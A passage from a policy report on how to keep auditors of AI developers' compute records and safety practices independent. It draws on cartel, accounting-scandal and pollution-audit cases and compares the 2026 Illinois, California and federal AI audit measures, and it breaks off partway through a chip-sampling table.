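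Keeping trips out of a company's expenses mattered because it left no trace of them for an investigator. In its *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003), the European Commission says AC-Treuhand set out the agreed market shares on "pink" and "red" papers that nobody could take off its premises. The Commission also accused the firm of mediating disputes and proposing market shares.

AC-Treuhand said it was a clerk following its clients' instructions. It argued that its market statistics were lawful because they told each producer the size of the market and its own share but nothing about its competitors, and that storing someone else's documents breaks no competition rule. It also accused Akzo, the producer that had confessed, of exaggerating the firm's role to draw attention away from its own. Akzo did have a motive, since a cartel's leader could lose its immunity from fines. But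 the tasks AC-Treuhand admitted were enough to decide the case. The court upheld the decision in 2008, ruling that a firm shares responsibility for a cartel if it makes even a minor contribution and either knows what the members are doing or could reasonably foresee it.

In 2003 the Commission fined the producers almost €70 million. It fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000, because it had rarely treated a consultancy as a member of a cartel before. In 2009 it fined the firm €174,000 for each of two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. AC-Treuhand had done similar paid work for those producers from 1993 to 2000, before its first fine.

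AC-Treuhand appealed again. In May 2015 Nils Wahl, an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, concluded that a consultancy outside the affected market could not be liable for helping a cartel there, as Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* reports. His reading has some logic, since a firm that sells no heat stabilisers has no competition to restrict. The court rejected it that October in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). The judges said the law bans all agreements that distort competition, whichever markets the parties operate in. Under AC-Treuhand's reading, producers could have hired outsiders to run their cartels, and the outsiders would not have been liable.

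They also refused to base the fines on AC-Treuhand's fees, which would measure the firm's gain but not the damage the cartels had done. Even so, its three fines total €349,000 for helping to run three cartels for more than six years, which is a weak deterrent.

AC-Treuhand had many of the skills that a custodian of compute records would need. If a treaty limited how much computation each developer could use, the custodian would have to collect confidential figures from rivals, have the figures audited, compare them with the limits and keep each company's figures secret from the others. AC-Treuhand did this kind of work for years, and the courts mention no leaks. The investigation started only because Akzo went to the Commission in 2000 to win immunity.

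A custodian with several developers as clients would also have to avoid becoming another AC-Treuhand. If it sent each developer detailed figures on its rivals' computing power, the developers could use them to agree to slow down and raise prices. It would be safer to send the details to the regulator and only broad totals to the developers.

### Why the barriers failed

Accounting firms often work for two rivals at once and promise each that the other will not learn its confidential information. They rely on information barriers, which are separate teams, rules and computer permissions that stop one part of a firm from learning what another part knows.

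| Firm | Barrier | What happened | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | PCAOB secrecy, and a deadline for changing audit papers | Inspection lists reached the firm under inspection | PCAOB staff leaked them, and KPMG's own quality office wanted them |
| PwC Australia | Confidentiality agreements | Government plans reached tax partners and helped them win clients | The man who signed them also advised the companies that the law targeted |
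| AC-Treuhand | Papers that could not leave the building | Evidence stayed hidden from competition authorities | It held, and it protected the cartel |

At KPMG, the people responsible for enforcing the barrier broke it. Middendorf's office was in charge of the firm's quality controls, so an employee who noticed something wrong would ordinarily have reported it to that office. PwC had even less protection, because Collins advised the government and its targets at the same time, and no barrier inside the firm could make him forget what he had learned from one when he advised the other. PwC could have kept him away from affected clients, but he was valuable to the Treasury and to those clients for the same reason.

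The most effective barrier in these cases was a software lock. In 2015 KPMG had the stolen list and the same motive to edit its papers as it had a year later, but it had already locked almost all of them, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed any. A lock works the same way whether or not the person in charge is honest. But it can't stop someone from reading names out over the phone, so a custodian would also need to limit who can open a record.

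The number of known leaks from accounting firms is probably a poor guide to the number of actual leaks. The KPMG leak came out because one partner was suspicious, and the PwC emails came out because a Senate committee published them. Large firms hold confidential files for thousands of clients, and very few leaks become public, so three scandals arguably show little about how often barriers fail.

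Tighter secrecy would not have helped against AC-Treuhand. Restricting access to a record leaves fewer people who can leak it, but also fewer who can tell a regulator what it contains. A regulator could reduce the second problem by holding its own sealed copy of each training log and an automatic list of everyone who had opened the custodian's copy. It would then know the log existed without relying on the custodian or on a confession from one of the custodian's clients.

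## Experiments with who chooses and pays the auditor

The studies of American audit fees could not compare auditors that companies hired with auditors that someone else hired. A pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, made that comparison possible in 2009. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which about half the factories kept hiring their own auditors and the rest had to accept one drawn at random.

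### Gujarat's pollution audits

The audits began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds studies of development programs. Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

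The court tried to prevent collusion. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The plants, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board gave these reports little more than a formal review.

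The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them by lot and changed four things there:

- They picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
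- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants hired auditors as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates for eight pollutants.

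| Plants | Auditors reported | Repeat measurements found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Had an auditor assigned and paid from the pool | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules cut false passes by about 80 percent. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent actually were. They reported 73 percent as just under the limit, where a pass was less likely to attract attention, but only 19 percent were in that range. Auditors who invented numbers had no reason to measure even the clean plants, so some plants were much cleaner than reported.

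The data don't support the explanation that honest auditors were simply keener to join the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at the assigned plants than at those under the old rules.

The assigned plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the board seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly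 over a limit, but usually did so, or cut off the plant's utilities, when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on honesty, because it depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

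Assigning auditors did not help with plants that stayed out of the system. In both years, roughly three in ten plants under each set of rules, new and old, filed no audit report. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. A developer's unregistered data center would pose the same problem, since even an honest auditor can't report on a site they are never sent to.

### Which part of the package worked

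The researchers gave each plant all of the changes or none, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor could receive higher pay and still invent readings if nobody repeated the measurements. If repeat measurements were the only change, plants could still hire auditors with a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at the old price would often have lost money by doing the work properly.

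The timing of the results suggests that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. But it began for every assigned plant at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat measurements also had an effect. After the colleges checked one of an auditor's clients late in the experiment, the auditor became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because it realised those plants could be checked too.

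The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package works, but it doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough. A government that paid auditors from a pool but changed nothing else might see little improvement.

### What happened to the reform

In 2012 the board approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and repeat measurements, but it had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Its software now assigns auditors across the state, and each plant pays a fixed price. The repeat measurements were dropped, and as of 2019 board officials still read the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to measure again. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later.

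Gujarat therefore runs a version that the experiment didn't test, so we can't assume that it still cuts false reports by 80 percent. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022), a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, found that the audit reports did not assess how polluting an industry was likely to be and that the public could not see the environmental information.

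Other Indian authorities have borrowed parts of the scheme. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) announced it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself, after charging each plant a fee. In return, it would exempt medium-risk plants from routine inspections, which would have removed an independent check on the auditors. By 2019 it had not carried out the plan, according to 3ie. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's 2025 national audit rules also require random assignment. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid.

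Assigning auditors at random costs little once the software exists, but repeat measurements cost money every year and embarrass auditors. A government that copied Gujarat's scheme for compute records would face the same temptation to keep random assignment and drop the second count of the chips.

### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea changed who chooses the auditor, but the company still pays. The change followed a 2015 accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding, according to Asia Business Daily. Under a law in force since November 2018, a listed company may choose its auditor for six years, and then a financial regulator assigns one for the next three. The rule also covers large unlisted companies whose owners manage them.

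During the assigned years, an auditor has much less to gain by pleasing the company. An auditor in the free years also knows that a firm the company did not choose will soon examine the same accounts.

The costs of assigning auditors are easier to see than the benefits. Audit fees, hours and hourly rates all rose, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. The longer hours suggest that auditors did more work, but the higher rates suggest that companies also lost bargaining power. *Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee* studied companies that had assigned auditors from 2020 to 2022 and found that fees fell when the companies could choose their own auditors again. Assigned auditors may have been overcharging, or competition may have pushed the price below the cost of a careful audit, as it did in Gujarat.

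When the regulator surveyed 156 companies with newly assigned auditors, the companies said that audit quality had hardly improved and complained of high fees and disputes between the old and new auditors. Investment banks, pension funds and credit rating agencies viewed the system favorably, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests*. Neither group is neutral, since the companies pay for scrutiny they may not want and the investors get it for free. Some of the disputes may be a sign of success, if the new auditor rejected something the old one had accepted.

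Business groups wanted to abolish the rule. Milder proposals would have extended the free period to nine years or cut the assigned period to two. In 2023 the government kept the original terms. Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* mentions a lack of research as one obstacle to changing them.

Since then the government has loosened the rule for some companies and tightened it for others. From May 2025, a company with outstanding accounting and audit governance can postpone its assigned period by three years. A plan from February 2026 would assign auditors to more unlisted companies, including large ones where someone has embezzled money. It would also let medium-sized accounting firms audit large listed companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection*. An assignment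 scheme for AI developers would also need to let medium-sized firms audit large companies, since consulting work would rule out some of the Big Four.

South Korea also checks its auditors' work much less often than the Gujarat experiment did. In *FSS pushes to shorten audit cycle to 10 years for Kospi*, Hong (2026) reports that the average review cycle is 20 years. Researchers want to shorten it to 10 years on the main stock market and 5 on the market for smaller companies, according to the same article. A 20-year cycle reaches about 5 percent of companies a year, while the colleges in Gujarat repeated 20 percent of the measurements.

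### Mandatory rotation in the European Union

The European Union limits how long a firm can audit the same company, but lets the company choose the next firm. Since 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers have generally had to change firms after ten years. A member state can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it hires two firms jointly. Germany allowed the longer periods but ended them in 2021 after the Wirecard scandal.

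An audit firm that knows a rival will take over has some reason to leave sound work behind. But auditors in Gujarat, who had to leave each plant after three years, still filed false reports because other plants would hire them for the same leniency. Each rotation also adds the extra cost of a first-year audit. A ten-year limit would be nearly useless for compute records because a developer could train several generations of models before the first change of auditor.

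### Other ways to pay for AI audits

Philanthropists and the developers themselves pay for most outside assessments of advanced AI today. Miles Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives in *Frontier AI Auditing* and note that a government or industry could combine them.

| Who pays | How it could work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | An insurer sends an auditor before covering a developer and charges more if the auditor finds problems | The insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover |
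| An industry levy | Every developer pays a compulsory fee to a central body, which hires the auditors | Developers may control the body that spends the money |
| A regulator's pool | The regulator collects fees, assigns the auditors and pays them | Politicians can cut the budget or put pressure on the regulator |
| Customers | Banks, hospitals and other large users of a model pay for its audit | Each customer would rather let another one pay |

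Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong motive to pay for accurate safety audits. They have less reason to pay for audits of compute records, because a secret training run that breaks a treaty might never lead to an insurance claim.

A levy would resemble the PCAOB's fee on listed companies, and it could be small. One cent per chip-hour would raise $216,000 from the 90-day run in the earlier example. But a fee on declared chip-hours would reward a developer for declaring fewer, so a flat fee or a share of revenue would be safer. The Public Oversight Board had no protection from the people who paid for it, and the body collecting the levy would need some.

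A regulator's pool has the best evidence because it is closest to what the researchers tested in Gujarat. It would work least well between countries. China would not trust an auditor that the US Commerce Department had chosen and paid, even if the department used a lottery.

Customers mostly want to know whether a model is reliable and keeps their data safe. A hospital has no obvious use for a list of the chips the model was trained on, and would probably refuse to pay for one.

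For financial audits, Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* suggests letting a "Red Team" search for problems and paying it a bounty for any it finds. Unlike an ordinary auditor, the team would gain by being suspicious. But an AI developer audited this way would have to open its most sensitive records to people who profit from accusing it, and somebody neutral would have to decide which accusations deserved payment.

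*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends none of these arrangements yet, because evidence on how well they work is limited. It also describes how assessors depend on developers for access, which changing who pays would not fix. Developers decide which outside assessors may examine their models, so an assessor who takes no money from a developer may still soften a criticism to avoid losing access to the next model. A law or treaty would have to give the auditor a right of entry, whoever pays.

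### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Defenders of the present system can reasonably argue that Gujarat's small audit firms, which sell reports for a few hundred dollars, are weak evidence of how Deloitte or PwC would behave, since those firms have far more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few large firms, and report some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees. The 29-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how often a Big Four firm would approve a false compute record.

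But a reputation for leniency can win clients too. The Big Four have thousands of audit clients, most of which benefit when investors trust their auditor. Perhaps a dozen developers would buy compute audits, and a firm that exposed one of them might worry about losing the others.

Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, since a few famous firms dominate that market too. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Being well known evidently did not stop that agency's fees from influencing its ratings.

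Andersen also had a famous name when it audited Enron's 1997 accounts. It found $51 million of problems, enough to cut the year's profit almost in half, and proposed corrections. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway, according to the Project On Government Oversight.

Liability works only if a false report is likely to come to light. Suppose a firm earns $5 million from a developer and would lose the account if it reported an undeclared run. If a false report has a 2 percent chance of coming to light, the firm gains by staying silent unless discovery would cost it more than $250 million:

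$5 million ÷ 0.02 = $250 million

If a second team repeated 20 percent of the audits and reliably caught false reports, a penalty of $25 million would be enough to deter them. Repeat audits could therefore make liability a serious threat even if developers kept paying their own auditors.

Someone must also be able to collect the money. Wirecard's investors are still struggling to make EY pay, and a government misled by a false training-run record would find it much harder to prove its loss. A law or contract would therefore have to set the penalty in advance.

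## The AI audit laws of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Two months later California passed two laws about these auditors. Two members of Congress have proposed a stricter federal system, and six companies have promised the White House to use outside auditors. These measures concern safety practices, not chips, but a firm checking compute records would probably work under these rules or later ones based on them. Under both the state laws and the federal bill, developers hire their own auditors.

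### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety plan. Among other things, the plan must explain how the company looks for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. From January 1, 2028, the company must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with these rules.

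The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Support from the companies that a law regulates is a reason to look closely at how much of the audit they control, though it doesn't make the law weak.

The enacted text supports a common reading of the Act, that developers pay for their audits, must keep the reports for a long time, and need not show the state an unredacted copy. However, the long retention is less useful than it sounds.

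The Act lets the developer choose the auditor, keep it for any number of years, and pay it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, which in auditing usually means an investment or a loan, so an audit firm could probably also sell the developer the kind of consulting work that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts.

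The developer must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If its only frontier model was deployed from 2028 to 2030, it would have to keep the report until 2035. Read literally, the rule would require a developer that always has some frontier model deployed to keep the report forever. The rule covers only the report, not the logs and test results behind it.

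The auditor has no duty to keep records and may be unable to, because the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. An auditor could therefore sign a report without having any audit papers to support it, and if Illinois ever appointed an inspector of AI audits, there might be no papers to review. The restrictions sensibly limit the number of copies of a developer's security plan that could be stolen. The Act could have addressed that risk by requiring the developer to store the auditor's notes under seal.

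Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may make any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If either office asks for the report, the Act provides for access "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

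The legislators exempted unredacted reports and audit papers in the state's possession from public-records requests, so they evidently thought the state might obtain them anyway. The attorney general could probably demand the unredacted report in a lawsuit. But suppose the auditor found that a developer had left a model out of its safety plan, and the developer blacked out that page as a trade secret. The attorney general would see only a short justification in its place, and would have to decide whether to sue without knowing what the page said.

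A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Even for the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

### California's registry and voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on September 9, 2026. Neither requires developers to be audited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the state's earlier law on frontier models does not require audits either, so demand for these auditors could be low at first.

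The first law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law. From January 1, 2029, auditors must join a public registry run by the state's Government Operations Agency before they can sell such an audit.

AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor must turn down a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client within the past twelve months, and nobody on the audit may discuss a job with the client during the audit. The auditor must also keep its report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years, three years longer than the auditor of a listed company must. The law protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct,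 while the whistleblower rules in the Illinois Act cover only developers' staff.

An auditor also may not evaluate a system that it designed or operated for the client. A firm that ran a developer's training log could not do a registered audit of that log. Licensed accounting firms would face much the same limit under their own profession's rules. AB 1405 treats them as independent if they follow those rules, including the AICPA's code, which already bars an auditor from hosting a client's records.

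This exemption spares accountants from having to follow two sets of rules on the same subject, and their own code is longer and better tested than the new one. But it also moves the investigation of complaints against them to the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants but has no particular knowledge of AI.

The agency may investigate other auditors after someone reports a violation, but the law doesn't require it to inspect anyone routinely. The audited company receives the report but is unlikely to complain that its audit was too lenient. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's staff, but they may also stay silent, as KPMG's staff did about the shared exam answers.

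The second law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates the official status of "independent verification organization" for auditors who specialise in measuring AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide what an applicant must show. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but may not depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must also set procedures for withdrawing the status that account for failings such as false statements, poor documentation and weak cybersecurity.

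The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore have a reason to buy an audit, but also to look for a friendly auditor, because they could show a jury a favorable report.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a separate AI standards and safety commission, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult outsiders, including engineers from competing AI companies.

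### The federal bill and the White House accord

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would require large developers to hire a verification organization licensed by the director of a federal AI standards center (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

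In July the two representatives introduced part of it as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two levels of audit. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years and took in more than $50 million would need a yearly compliance audit. The rules for this audit closely follow the Illinois text, including the limits on what the auditor may copy, but a developer that publishes a redacted document would also have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Another clause gives officials who request the audit report only the redacted version, so Congress would need to settle which rule applies.

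The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not redact it first. Both the developer and the verifier would keep the full report and the supporting materials for at least five years, and federal officials could demand all of it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

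The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Of these measures, this is the closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't set a frequency for these assessments or require a different verifier to do them.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would punish leniency, but it would also encourage verifiers to write long lists of criticisms to protect themselves.

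The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The sponsors have a practical case, because a small verifier could neither pay nor insure against a billion-dollar claim and might refuse the work. But the protection would remove much of the financial risk of a careless assessment, leaving the loss of a licence as the main threat. It would not cover a false chip count that led to no catastrophe.

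A bipartisan AI oversight bill was introduced in the House (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. If it became law, Illinois could let developers satisfy the state's rules by complying with the federal ones, provided the federal audits were at least as strict.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law. It could still help a later law by getting companies used to outside auditors. None of the three commitments would create a chip registry, although Nvidia signed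 the accord and its sales records would be one of the best checks on what developers declare.

### The measures compared

The accord is missing from this table because it sets no binding rules to compare.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Audited company | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers |
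| Who pays | Developer | Audited company may pay | Developer | Developer, by implication |
| Banned ties | A financial interest in either direction | Ties that impair independence, auditing one's own work, and job talks during the audit | A financial interest in either direction | Commerce Department would write the rules |
| Who licenses and inspects the auditor | Nobody | State registers or designates auditors; no routine inspections | Nobody | Under Secretary licenses verifiers and can order extra assessments |
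| Who sees the unredacted report | Developer; no explicit right for the state | Audited company; the agency may seek information when it investigates an auditor | Developer and probably the Under Secretary | Developer and Under Secretary; attorney general on request |
| How long records last | Developer keeps the report while a model is deployed, plus 5 years | Under AB 1405, the auditor keeps the report and evidence for 10 years | Same as Illinois | Developer and verifier keep the report and evidence for at least 5 years |
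| Compute records | Not required | Not required | Not required by the audit provisions | Not required by the audit provisions |

The Illinois Act and the federal bill apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so both depend on a compute record, though neither requires one. On the chips from the earlier example, a run of 70 million chip-hours performs about 1.01 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization, just above the threshold, but only 9.8 × 10^25 at 39 percent. A developer near the threshold could therefore escape the rules by reporting utilization one percentage point lower, which outsiders can hardly check. The biggest developers are probably too far above the threshold for this to help them, but a newer company might not be.

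Both measures also add the computing used for later fine-tuning to the original run's total, so an auditor would need the logs of every run that contributed to a model.

An auditor in Illinois might still examine compute records. The safety plan has to cover all of a developer's frontier models, and the best way to check for an omitted model is to review how the developer used its chips over the year. The Act gives the auditor access to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which should include training logs. But it doesn't require the developer to create or keep those logs, so they may not exist when the auditor asks for them.

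### An auditor of auditors

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a body modelled on the PCAOB should oversee the firms that audit AI developers. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties to developers, standard contracts that stop a developer from steering what the auditor examines, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

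Standard contracts would fix a weakness in Illinois, where the developer writes the security rules that determine whether its auditor can keep notes. Waiting periods would help against some abuses but not others. If Brian Sweet had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, his list of 2015 inspections would have been out of date when he arrived. But a waiting period would not have stopped Jeffrey Wada, who passed on the later lists while still working at the PCAOB.

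The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act is the nearest equivalent to the overseer that Brundage and colleagues describe. The Under Secretary could see a verifier's evidence but would not have to review it on any schedule, whereas the PCAOB must inspect the largest audit firms every year. The job would be much smaller than the PCAOB's. If a dozen developers each received two reports a year, inspectors could review all 24 instead of judging the rest from a sample. The PCAOB reviewed more than twice as many audits at Deloitte alone in 2025.

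The small market would also limit what the overseer could do about a bad verifier. With three or four licensed firms, revoking one licence could leave several developers without a verifier, so the government might prefer a quiet warning, just as it chose to settle with KPMG in 2005. The overseer would also answer to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department both promotes and restricts American exports. The SEC's replacement of most of the PCAOB's board in 2026 suggests that a change of politics can quickly affect an audit regulator. An official inside a department would have even less protection.

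The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard for part of this work. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to use widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and SB 813 directs the state agency to consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as a verifier. AEF-1 could therefore influence California's rules without another vote in the legislature.

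AEF-1 governs how an evaluator works with a developer but doesn't explain how to count chips or test a training log. Illinois calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed the standards of that name for financial statements. Someone would have to write the rules for compute records, including how many chips to sample and what evidence of utilization to accept. Without them, an overseer would struggle to show that an auditor had done too little.

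### Too few experts and too few clients

Most people who understand how companies train advanced models work for those companies, so critics can fairly ask who will do the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That is a short time to create a profession, and the date is fixed whether or not enough good auditors exist. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because its verification requirement would start a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client.

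Both measures let an auditor use outside expertise. Illinois accepts a firm that has experience contracting with AI safety specialists, and a federal verifier could subcontract parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it. An accounting firm could therefore manage the audit and hire specialists for the technical questions. The danger is that the partner who signs the report can't tell whether the specialists are right.

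The shortage would matter less for audits of compute records than for safety audits, because judging whether a model could help make a weapon takes rare knowledge. Matching serial numbers to invoices, or declared chip-hours to electricity bills, is close to what accountants and computer auditors already do. They would need specialists for narrower questions, such as whether a utilization figure is plausible or whether the saved model states came from the logged run.

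Stricter rules on personal ties would make the shortage worse, because the obvious recruits are people who have just left a developer. California's twelve-month rule is a reasonable compromise, since it bars former employees only from auditing subjects they worked on at their old company. A five-year ban would make the audits look more independent but might leave few people able to do them.

The small number of clients is a harder problem to solve. If a dozen developers were split equally among four verifiers, each verifier would get a third of its audit income from each of its three clients. That is more than the 27 percent that Enron supplied at Andersen's Houston office. If a regulator capped each client at 15 percent of a verifier's income, a verifier with no other business would need at least seven clients. Twelve developers could then support only one such verifier, unless developers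 hired more than one each.

A Big Four firm could easily meet that limit because it has thousands of other clients. But Andersen as a whole also got less than 1 percent of its revenue from Enron. The partners in a firm's AI practice would still have only a few developers to work for, and their careers could depend on keeping those clients. A cap would therefore have to apply to the practice or to each partner's portfolio, where it would be as hard to meet as it is for a specialist.

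The FRONTIER Act leaves the problem of verifier independence to later rules. Verifiers would have to report their sources of income and show "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry", even though that industry would hire them. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report annually on whether verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, before any developer had to hire a verifier. Congress could therefore act on it early, but the report could contain little evidence of how verifiers treat paying clients.

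With so few developers, it is more practical to stop them from choosing their own verifiers. A regulator could divide the twelve developers among the four verifiers and reshuffle them every few years. Each verifier would still get all its audit income from the industry, but it would have about three clients whether its reports were harsh or lenient. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law, so the state already has a way to collect the money.

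## Testing an accounting firm as keeper of compute records

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 AI chips in five data centers, some owned and some rented. It pays an accounting firm to keep its chip registry and training-run records, check them, and release them to a regulator when the law requires. A dishonest developer could list chips it doesn't have, leave out chips it does have, or use listed chips for a training run it never declares. An auditor's ordinary methods work well against false entries but much less well against omissions.

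### Counting the chips on the list

The firm begins with existence. It picks serial numbers at random from the registry and sends staff to find those chips. Suppose 1 percent of the entries are false, so that 1,000 of the chips are not there. Each check then has a 99 percent chance of landing on a real chip, and the chance that n checks all do so is:

0.99^n

At 299 checks this falls just below 5 percent, so the firm has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the size of the shortfall but hardly at all on the length of the list, so a list of a million chips would also need about 299 checks. The last column of the table assumes, as in the earlier example, that each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40 percent of it.

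| False entries | Missing chips | Checks for 95 percent confidence | What the missing chips could compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | 3.1 × 10^25 operations |
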